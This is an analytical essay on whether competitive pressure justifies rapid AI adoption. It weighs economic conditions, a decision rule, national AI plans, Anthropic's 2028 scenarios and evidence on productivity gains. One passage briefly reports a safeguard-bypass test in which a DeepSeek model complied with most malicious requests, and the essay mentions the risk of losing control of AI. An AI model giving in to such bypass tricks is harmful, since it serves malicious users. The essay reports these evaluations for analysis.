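# Competitive Pressure Arguments for Rapid AI Adoption and When They Hold Up

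## What the argument claims and the conditions it needs

The competitive pressure argument for rapid AI adoption is that an organisation should adopt AI quickly because its rivals are doing so, and falling behind them would do it more harm than moving in haste. Saving money can justify buying an AI system whether or not a company has rivals, but competitive pressure is a reason to buy it soon. According to the argument, even if waiting a year would bring a cheaper and more reliable system, the company should not wait, because its competitors would pull ahead in the meantime.

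People make the argument about firms, states and frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models. For firms, the feared loss is usually customers and profit. In Harvard Business Review, McKinsey argued that companies that do not invest seriously in AI are betting "wrongly" that time is on their side, and could lose around 20% of their cash flow by 2030. The figure is a consultancy's projection, so it illustrates the argument but does not test it. For states, the feared loss may be national income, influence or military security. For laboratories, it is the chance to build the most powerful systems first.

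### Adoption and development

Adoption means putting existing AI systems to use in a firm, agency or army, while development means building more capable ones. A hospital that buys software to write up its doctors' notes is adopting AI, and a laboratory that trains a new model is developing it. The warning that a country must not "fall behind in AI" can refer to either, and speakers often do not say which.

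Leading in AI development and leading in AI use do not go together as closely as the warning suggests. According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), the United States led the world in both AI infrastructure and frontier model development at the end of 2025 but ranked only 24th in the share of working-age people who use AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) shows that it rose to 21st in the first quarter of 2026, with 31.3%, while the United Arab Emirates ranked first with 70.1%.

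One can consistently want AI development to slow down and companies to adopt AI faster. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*, wrote that an Anthropic researcher's public resignation had strengthened the case for slowing AI down, but that companies were still adopting it far too slowly. The economic case for faster adoption rests on the idea that a technology enriches the places that use it, wherever it came from. "Adoption creates prosperity" is part of the motto of the British Chambers of Commerce's *AI Adoption Superpower Book* (2026), and the economics of technology gives it some support. Hall and Khan argued in *Adoption of New Technology* (2003) that diffusion, more than invention, ultimately sets the pace of productivity growth, since a new technology may do little for anyone's well-being until many people use it.

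The case for hurrying development has a different shape, and two of its critics have given a careful account of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe a view they call AGI Racing. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI agents at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. On the racing view, some actor, most often the US government, should speed up its own AI development so as to reach AGI before anyone else. The view rests on four assumptions:

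- Building AGI soon is technically feasible.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an advantage large enough for complete world domination.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage.
- Some other actor is already racing, or is likely to.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum exclude the milder claim that AI progress would help a country against its competitors without letting it dominate them. They say that a race needs a finishing line and that "there is no GDP race". A country whose economy grows more slowly than its neighbour's may still catch up. This distinction seems right to me, whether or not one accepts the racing view, because most arguments for national adoption are about growth and have no finishing line, while the strongest arguments for national development assume one.

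### Absolute and relative productivity

Productivity is output per worker or per unit of all inputs. An organisation's absolute productivity is its own level, and its relative productivity is that level compared with a rival's. Suppose two accountancy firms each complete 100 tax returns per employee in a month, and AI raises the figure to 120. If both firms adopt AI, each becomes 20% more productive in absolute terms, but their relative productivity is unchanged. If only one adopts it, the other still completes 100 returns per employee, but its productivity falls to about 83% of its rival's.

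Whether that drop does any harm depends on how the two are connected. *Competitiveness* (Krugman, 1994) contrasts companies with countries. Coca-Cola and Pepsi are almost purely rivals because hardly any of Coca-Cola's sales go to Pepsi's workers, so one company's success tends to hurt the other. Large industrial countries also sell competing products, but they are each other's main customers and suppliers, and a more productive neighbour offers a bigger market and better or cheaper imports. Krugman granted that faster growth abroad can reduce a country's status and power, but denied that this is the same as a lower standard of living.

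A model in *Cognitive Debt* (2026) puts the absolute and the relative part into one formula. Each person's payoff in a given period is

u = y − χ × max(0, ȳ − y)

where y is the person's own output, ȳ is the average output of everyone, and χ (the Greek letter chi) measures how heavily the labour market or the employer punishes those who fall below the average. With χ at zero only absolute output counts. With χ at 0.5, someone who produces 100 when the average is 120 ends up with 90. In the model's equilibrium everyone behaves alike, so nobody is below average and nobody pays the penalty. The threat of it is still enough to make people rely on AI more than is good for them as a group.

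In some contests, only rank matters. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models one such contest, the market for research assistants who hope to enter doctoral programmes. A supervisor who uses AI to increase an assistant's visible output improves that assistant's chances and worsens everyone else's. Once all supervisors do this, the assistants rank where they did before, and the extra effort of keeping up has absorbed the technology's benefit. Each supervisor had a sound competitive reason to adopt AI, but the profession as a whole gained little.

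### The five conditions

For competition to justify haste, five things have to be true.

1. Adoption yields a material gain. A baker who buys a faster oven gains nothing if the shop already bakes all the bread it can sell.
2. A rival's gain harms you. A better coffee machine in the café across the street takes your customers, and the same machine in another town does not.
3. A late start leaves a lasting gap. A household that buys a dishwasher a year after its neighbours has clean plates the same evening, but a child who takes up the violin five years late may trail for a long time.
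4. Waiting saves less than it costs. Holding out for the January sales makes a winter coat cheaper, at the price of a cold December.
5. The rival's pace does not depend on yours. A train leaves at eight however early the passengers arrive, whereas hotel guests who see a neighbour claim a deckchair at seven will come down at six the next day.

The gain from adopting AI has to justify the cost of switching to it. Hall and Khan point out that the benefits of a new technology arrive year by year, while many of the costs, especially the cost of learning to use it, come at the start and cannot be recovered. They therefore describe the choice as adopting now or later, rather than adopting or never adopting. If AI brings a firm's rivals no real gain, they cannot use it to undercut the firm, and the competitive argument fails.

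Economists call it business stealing when one firm's adoption of a technology lowers another's profit. Its extent depends on the market and the technology. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Early adopters of AI will share a global profit pool*, banks that were late to install cash machines ran less risk because competition around the machines was weak, while stronger competition around IT systems made late adoption riskier across industries.

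The length of the gap is where development and adoption differ most. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can shut its rivals out of a patent race altogether. The result turns on whether a firm that is behind can "leapfrog" into the lead. A company that merely buys AI from a supplier is in a more forgiving position, since a late buyer gets the current version, which may well be better than the one the early buyer learned on. Even among companies that launch new products, moving first is no guarantee. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, cites work by Golder and Tellis on 50 markets in which almost half of the pioneers failed and late movers did better on average. (Those were sellers of new products and not users of new tools, so the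 finding bears on AI adoption only indirectly.)

Companies can easily underrate what they save by waiting. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Wait-and-See Could Be a Costly AI Strategy* advises them to "decisively reject" waiting and to adopt at scale as soon as feasible. A body of economic work on investments that a firm cannot undo counters this advice. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth $1,100 on average, so building it now yields an expected profit of $300. A firm that waits a year can choose to build only if the price has gone up, and the value of that plan today is $386. Waiting is worth $86 more, even though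 it forgoes a year's sales, because the firm avoids owning a factory if the price falls.

If the factory costs less than $642, Pindyck's firm should build at once, because the lost sales then outweigh the value of knowing the price. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) reports simulations in which, under reasonable assumptions, it was best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost of investing. These results depend on the investment being irreversible. A firm can easily cancel a monthly software subscription, so it risks little by starting early, but it cannot recover the money it spends retraining staff and rebuilding procedures around one AI system. Waiting also lets a firm see how early adopters fare, and all it loses is time. Pindyck allows that competition can override these considerations when a rival is about to enter a market that has room for only one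 firm.

The condition people most often leave unstated is that the rival's pace does not depend on yours. It resembles the assumption in AGI Racing that someone else is racing or will race, but it is stronger, since a rival may be racing only because you are. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state can influence whether its opponents race. Among ordinary firms the influence may be weaker. In a survey experiment that Harvard D3 summarised, firms underestimated the share of their competitors that had adopted AI or robotics by about 25 percentage points on average. When the researchers told some firms the true figures, those firms became more inclined to adopt robotics but barely changed their plans for AI. That is some reason to treat rivals' adoption of AI as independent of your own, though the experiment measured stated plans, and firms may respond more sharply to a known rival's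 move than to an average.

### A decision rule

Both Pindyck and Hoppe weigh the cost of delay, which includes forgone earnings and the risk that a rival moves first, against the benefit of waiting. A simplified version of that comparison needs four quantities:

- b is the yearly gain from adopting, whatever rivals do.
- L is the yearly loss from being behind rivals who have adopted.
- D is the length of the gap in years.
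- c is the total that waiting saves, through cheaper tools, fewer mistakes and lower risk.

An organisation should adopt now if (b + L) × D exceeds c. If it is less than c, the organisation should wait despite its rivals. Competition changes the decision only when b × D is below c and (b + L) × D is above it. If b × D already exceeds c, the organisation should adopt now even if it has no rivals.

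Take a firm for which b is 2, L is 3 and c is 4, all in millions, and D is one year. The gain of 2 million alone does not justify giving up savings of 4 million. Adding the loss from being behind brings the total to 5 million, so the firm should adopt now. If L is only 1 million, the total is 3 million and the firm should wait. The table adds two variations.

| Case | b | L | D | c | b × D | (b + L) × D | Decision |
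|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rivalry | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Adopt now, because of competition |
| Weak rivalry | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Wait |
| Weak rivalry, longer gap | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 | Adopt now, because of competition |
| Large gain | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 | Adopt now, with or without rivals |

The split between b and L matches the profit levels in a 1981 model by the economist Reinganum, which Hoppe describes. Two firms each earn P0 before either adopts and a higher profit, P2, once both have. If only one adopts, the other earns PF, which is less than P0. Catching up is therefore worth P2 − PF. Of this, P2 − P0 is the gain to each firm when both adopt (b), and P0 − PF is the loss from being the only firm that hasn't adopted (L). In the model, a firm that adopts alone earns more than P2. The rule leaves out this extra profit, so it understates the case for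 speed when a firm has a real chance of being first.

Using a single D for both losses is another simplification, which works well enough when a late adopter catches up soon after it starts. When a short delay leaves a long gap, b applies only during the delay, while L applies throughout the gap. AGI Racing is the extreme case, because if the winner can dominate everyone else permanently, the loss from being behind never ends and no ordinary saving from waiting can match it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Supporters of racing can add that c is small, because research on making AI behave as intended needs more capable models to study, so slowing down would delay safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing greatly increases the risk of catastrophe,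 which makes c far larger, and they doubt that the first to build AGI could dominate the rest, which makes L smaller.

The rule treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, just as each person in the *Cognitive Debt* model treats average output as fixed, although everyone's choices together determine it. In the example with strong rivalry, if the rival would wait as long as the firm does, the firm loses nothing to the rival by waiting. Adopting early would then gain 2 million but give up 4 million in savings, so the firm should wait. If the firm's early move instead prompts the rival to move faster still and stay ahead, the firm gives up 4 million in savings to gain 2 million and still loses 3 million a year to its rival. Even where firms could pre-empt each other, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) found in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* that late adoption by both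 can be an equilibrium if the gain from moving first is small enough.

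## Who makes the argument and how they put it

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a national strategy also titled "Winning the Race". The plan says on its first page that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. It calls for faster development and adoption, so that America has the world's most powerful AI systems and also leads in applying them. It describes slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, as the current bottleneck, and blames distrust of the technology, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. In response, it calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry.

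The signatories promise an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", but they give no figure for the gain. They recommend measuring how much AI increases productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as healthcare and agriculture, so they evidently considered its size unsettled. They support the idea that a lead lasts mainly by comparing AI competition to the space race. Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), object in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI competition has no end point like the space race's flag on the Moon. The White House also takes the rivals' pace as given. President Trump writes in the plan's epigraph that competitors "race to exploit these technologies", but he doesn't say what they would do if the United States slowed down.

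The case is more specific about armies and exports. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a database copy of the text, warns that the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" AI to keep their global pre-eminence. It also argues that allies who cannot buy American AI will turn to America's rivals and come to depend on them. The export argument at least describes how a late start could leave a lasting gap, since a country that has built its systems on one supplier's chips and models may find it expensive to switch.

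### From adoption to "super intelligence"

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and one of the plan's signatories, took the case for adoption abroad in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) called adoption "the critical bottleneck" and warned that developing countries were falling behind developed ones. He advised governments to adopt the best available technology now, while their own companies work on alternatives, and not to stay out of the market until they have "tried and failed to build full self-sufficiency". His argument that waiting does more harm than good doesn't depend on rivalry, because a country that goes without useful software for five years loses the benefit whether or not its neighbours have it. But Kratsios was also promoting American exports, and in the same speech he announced new financing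 to help developing countries import American AI.

In September, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up, a reporter asked Trump whether it should. According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he replied that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that losing the edge to China would be a national security threat. Both men accepted that AI needs some guardrails, and Trump suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. His slogan implies the second and third conditions in their strongest form, that the loser loses everything and cannot recover, but he gave no evidence for either.

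Nine days later he told the United Nations that US documents would call AI "super intelligence", and he promised to encourage the technology instead of reining it in, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. An executive order to replace the term followed on 29 September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). On the government website *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, the Action Plan's opening sentence now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The policies have changed less than the name. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, another official site, lists school lessons, data-centre permits, technology exports and a programme that applies AI to science under the new heading. Much of the policy is about getting existing machines built, sold and used, though the slogan could suggest a plan to build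 superhuman ones.

### Adoption plans in China and Europe

In China's main adoption plan, the case for speed rests almost entirely on what China would gain in absolute terms, rather than on beating rivals. The State Council (2025), the country's central government, issued the plan in August 2025 as its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative. It set a target for the use of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The council wants AI to speed up scientific discovery, improve farming, fill jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, and help care for children and the elderly. It describes AI as an international public good, though it also mentions national security. In the notation of the decision rule, the council argues from b and leaves out L. It gives no estimate of b, but it acknowledges that AI may threaten some employment.

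Americans who cite AI Plus as proof of a race to AGI are relying on weak evidence. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different direction partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to constraints on the industry. One constraint is a shortage of chips, so Chinese developers may not be holding back entirely by choice. The State Council also calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters, and in 2017 it set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. Several heads of Chinese AI companies say they are pursuing AGI, though with far less money than their American counterparts.

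The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, is also mainly about using AI. The Commission asks organisations to consider AI whenever they make strategic decisions, weighing its benefits and risks, and it set aside about €1 billion to support adoption. Its competitive concern is dependence on foreign suppliers, so it also encourages public bodies to buy European. This can conflict with adopting AI quickly, because a ministry that insists on a European product may have to wait when it could buy sooner from an American company, as Kratsios recommends.

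### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The laboratories' version of the argument is mostly about the frontier. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, contrasts two futures. In the first, the US government has tightened its controls on chip exports and stopped Chinese laboratories from copying American models, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, Beijing has deployed AI faster than the democracies have, and Chinese companies are selling cheap, adequate systems around the world.

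Anthropic gives three reasons for wanting the first future. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI may remove that need. A government with early access to a model that can find and exploit software flaws, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can, could use it against other countries' infrastructure. And if the two sides are nearly level, companies will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, while governments will hesitate to regulate them. The company supports this last point with figures on Chinese practice. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When a US government centre used a well-known trick for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest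 that Chinese laboratories take less care, but they don't show that a longer American lead would make American laboratories more careful.

Anthropic argues that the gap can last because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and the resulting models help build their successors. It cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But it rejects the word "race", which the White House embraces by comparing AI to the space race, because it expects an ongoing contest with no finish line.

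Anthropic names domestic adoption as one of four fronts in this contest, and warns that a country with slightly weaker models could win by using them better. But none of its three closing recommendations concerns domestic adoption. Two would hold back Chinese laboratories, and the third would promote American exports. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument without concluding that an American hospital should adopt AI quickly. All three recommendations would also help Anthropic commercially, since it competes with those laboratories and says they copy its models.

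The table compares the four fullest statements of the case.

| Condition | The White House | Kratsios | State Council | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material gain | Asserted, no estimate | Asserted, no estimate | Asserted, no estimate | Asserted, with examples from software security |
| A rival's gain harms you | Asserted | Not needed | Not needed | Asserted, citing Chinese surveillance and hacking |
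| Lasting gap | Assumed, by analogy with the space race | Assumed | Not needed | Argued from computing power |
| Waiting saves too little | Assumed | Asserted | Assumed | Argued: a lead now buys time for safety later |
| Rival's pace is independent | Assumed | Not needed | Not needed | Partly denied |

In the last and most important entry for Anthropic, the company claims that Chinese laboratories keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If so, their pace depends on America's, because every new American model gives them more to copy. Anthropic wants to block the copying, but Arbel and Tokson doubt that anyone can fully contain the knowledge. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a reasoning model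 four months later. Export controls might slow that kind of catching up, but competitors would still learn from each release what is possible.

### Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, answered Anthropic in his newsletter, ChinAI. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded. The most important is that new capabilities will spread almost at once. Anthropic had written that a government could put a new military capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that his research on more than ten general-purpose technologies found much slower timelines. Electricity took decades to transform armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. A whole army or economy would have far more to reorganise than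 a team of three OpenAI engineers who were building a product without writing any code by hand. Even they had to reorganise their work, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up what the AI had produced.

Export controls may push China to develop its own advanced chips. That drawback matters more if, as Ding argues, AI will affect national power slowly, over a decade, say, rather than two years. One reader replied that Ding had not taken seriously the prospect of AI improving massively within a short time. Ding does allow that self-improving AI could spread faster than earlier technologies. The disagreement is over whether better AI could also do the slow work of reorganisation. Electricity could not redesign the factories that used it, so its history cannot settle that question.

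He also disputes the idea that China would win on adoption if its models were nearly as good as America's. Across all businesses, China's rate of cloud computing adoption is half the American rate, despite strong domestic suppliers. This is good evidence against assuming that a government can get rapid adoption by ordering it. However, Anthropic's claim is more conditional than Ding makes it sound. Anthropic says that China could gain an advantage if it integrates AI more quickly and effectively, and its second scenario describes a world where that has happened.

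Ding's complaint about dates is weaker. He notes that Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 and that Anthropic now writes about 2028. But Anthropic expects such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier forecast. Ding is more persuasive when he objects to the idea that there are only two possible futures to choose between. He points out that American and Chinese AI are already intertwined. The American company Perplexity, for example, has offered its subscribers a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

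Ding deals with the remaining three assumptions in footnotes. He grants "some validity" to the fear that Beijing would get first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, because Chinese rules may require companies to report software flaws to the state, but he finds those rules ambiguous. On distillation, he mostly questions whether Anthropic is the right company to complain, given that it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. This does not address whether the copying happens. He is not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer, and he warns that tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants.

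### What companies hear from their advisers

Companies hear a more commercial version of the argument. McKinsey warns them about lost cash flow, and MIT Sloan Management Review advises them not to wait. Both assume that competitors will turn AI into an advantage. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, so it profits if its readers are worried.

Steptoe's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* gives companies another motive to adopt AI. The law firm tells clients in every industry that a plan for integrating AI into their business and their government affairs strategy will bring "significant dividends", since helping America compete in AI will be a "skeleton key" to federal support. On this advice, a company might gain from adopting AI even if the software did not raise its output. Companies that sell software, which gain customers as AI use widens, like the national argument too.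 In the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, praises the plan's mission to win the race and speed up the development and use of AI.

### How the race became a lobbying argument

US officials began to fear losing an AI race in 2017, when China published its plan to become a world leader in the field. Transformer summarises research on how American companies used that fear. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind Chinese competitors. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when Congress was considering how to regulate his company. Defence contractors used the same fear to ask for more military spending on AI. Transformer doesn't claim that everyone involved was insincere.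 Its primary funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic, one of the companies Transformer criticises.

OpenAI was making this argument by 2017, when Sam Altman, now its chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch". In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. It used the rivalry to argue for faster construction of data centres, which would help development, and for more government use of AI, which is adoption. It also cited China as a reason to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. OpenAI thus used the same threat to justify measures that would need quite different evidence.

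People can cite the same threat to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China falls further behind. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls such controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies want the United States to stay ahead, so a legislator can agree that there is a race and still not know how to vote on export controls.

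In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the website that carried the warning. The following year, the campaign widened to state AI laws in general. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group who called a proposed ten-year moratorium on state regulation "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist who said a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country down. A group funded by Meta ran advertisements about protecting America's competitive edge.

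Supporters reasonably argue that following fifty sets of rules can cost more than following one. But that would be true without China, and a single federal standard would solve the problem without removing protections. To tie the argument to China, supporters would have to show that a particular state law slows American AI, that the delay is long enough to affect the country's position, and that the resulting harm exceeds whatever the law prevents. The slogans leave out all three points. The White House was more careful in its Action Plan, which proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with "burdensome" rules but said Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

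## How much AI adoption has raised output so far

The White House, Kratsios and China's State Council all say that adopting AI brings a material gain, but none gives a figure. Economists have tried to measure the gain for single tasks, for firms and for whole economies. AI has made some tasks much faster, but most firms that use it have seen little change in sales per worker.

### How many organisations use AI

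About 25% of US business establishments use AI, and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Other surveys produce much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% said their firms used AI. The survey counted robotics and older kinds of machine learning as well as chatbots. The paper notes that adoption estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, probably because samples and questions differ.

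Much of this use is light. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year as of August 2026, but only 16% used it daily. The executives in the four-country survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in a firm-level study that surveyed 734 executives, describe adoption as widespread but shallow, and consisting mostly of buying subscriptions. An "adopter" in these figures can therefore be a company that has rebuilt its operations around AI or one where a few people have chatbot accounts.

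### Gains on single tasks

Some of the clearest evidence that AI has raised output comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies as agents typed to customers. Because some agents received it months before others, the economists could compare the two groups over the same period. The assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by about 15% on average. Less skilled and newer agents gained the most, while the most experienced gained little. Support work suits this kind of tool unusually well because customers often ask similar questions and the company already counts how many it resolves.

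Experienced programmers fared worse at first. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a trial between February and June 2025 (METR, 2026). Sixteen developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them faster, and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

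METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers in 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Other developers refused to take part, though some may have been put off by a pay cut from $150 an hour to $50.

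### What happens to the time saved

A worker who finishes tasks faster may still not produce much more of value. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) ran between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR suggests that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that the project does not much need because AI makes it much faster to build. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined the seven respondents with the most extreme estimates, who each reported at least a tenfold increase on two measures. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

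The parts of a job that AI does not speed up also limit the total. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job takes

(1 − p) + p/s

of its former time. For a developer who spends 40% of the week writing code and now writes it three times as fast, this comes to 0.6 + 0.4/3, or about 73%. The developer can do 36% more work in a week, rather than 200% more. If colleagues cannot review the extra code any faster, the team may release no more software than before.

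Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accountancy, software development and teaching. About 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks. But some of their new tasks existed only because of AI. Of the new AI-related tasks that workers described, 35% involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work, largely from monitoring and responding to pupils' chatbot use.

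The Danish economists then linked the survey to administrative records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, earnings and hours had changed no differently for chatbot users than for comparable non-users, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day. Output may still have risen, because a firm can keep the gains without raising pay, and the records of firms' revenue ended in 2022. But an earlier version of the paper, by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saving at only 3%, which would leave little effect on pay or hours to detect.

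Much of the time AI saves goes to a small share of workers. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) asked 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026 how much time AI saved them. A third used it at least monthly and saved an hour a week or more, but 8% of workers accounted for half of all the hours saved. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found in November that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort. Both surveys rely on workers' own estimates, which METR's study of developers showed can be far wrong.

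Fitting AI to a particular business costs money too. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients. A computer vision system that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build. Measured by pay, only 23% of the work such systems could help with was worth automating. Those estimates use 2022 wages and assume a purpose-built system. A bakery that could photograph its flour and ask a general chatbot would pay much less, though it would still need to find out whether the answers were reliable.

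### What firms and economies have gained

In the four-country survey, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. Yotzov and colleagues asked the rest to choose between ranges, counted a small gain as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, and calculated an average gain of 0.29% across all firms. If firms without AI gained nothing, the average for firms that use it is about 0.4%. The 11% of firms that noticed any effect gained an average of about 2.6%, while the typical adopter noticed no gain.

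Executives expect larger gains over the next three years, averaging 1.4% overall and 2.3% in the United States. Yotzov and colleagues show that executives predict their own firms' sales and employment well, but their predictions about AI may be less accurate. In the survey behind McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of respondents who reported that AI had reduced their workforce was about half the share who had expected this a year earlier. Eight in ten of McKinsey's respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, while 89% of executives in the other survey saw no effect on sales per employee. The two surveys asked different people, but the contrast suggests that individual productivity gains often don't increase a firm's sales.

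Baslandze and colleagues also found a "productivity paradox", the term economists use when a technology spreads without a matching rise in measured productivity. They think this is most likely because the revenue arrives late. The labour productivity gains that executives reported came mainly from new products and higher demand. These gains take longer to appear than the immediate savings from a smaller wage bill, because a firm that uses AI to design a better product still has to sell it.

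Estimates for whole economies are mostly forecasts, and they disagree widely. Yotzov and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs) in the United States by at most 0.66% over ten years. His method multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that made up 5% of the economy, the gain would be 0.75%. Briggs and Kodnani, two Goldman Sachs economists, expected labour productivity, or output per worker, to rise by an extra 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, which compounds to about 16%. The two figures are not strictly comparable because they use different measures of productivity. Low estimates leave out most of what AI might do beyond today's tasks, while high estimates assume that firms reorganise quickly.

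Building data centres also adds to GDP, whether or not their customers become more productive, so growth during a construction boom is poor evidence of a gain from adoption. US investment in AI hardware is now $697 billion above its 2022 level, equal to 2.1% of GDP, according to the Goldman figures in Lichtenberg's article.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed the productivity J-curve to explain disappointing early figures. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to train people, organise its data and redesign its procedures. The accounts record the cost of this work but mostly do not count the result as output. Measured productivity therefore dips at first, then rises when the new procedures begin to increase output.

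Suppose a company of 100 people moves ten of them from serving customers to preparing for AI for a year. Sales fall by 10% while the number of employees stays the same, so measured productivity falls from 100 to 90. The ten then return to their old jobs, and the new procedures raise everyone's output by 15%. Measured productivity rises 28%, from 90 to 115. Because the preparation work isn't counted as output, the figures understate what the company achieved in the first year and therefore exaggerate its progress in the second.

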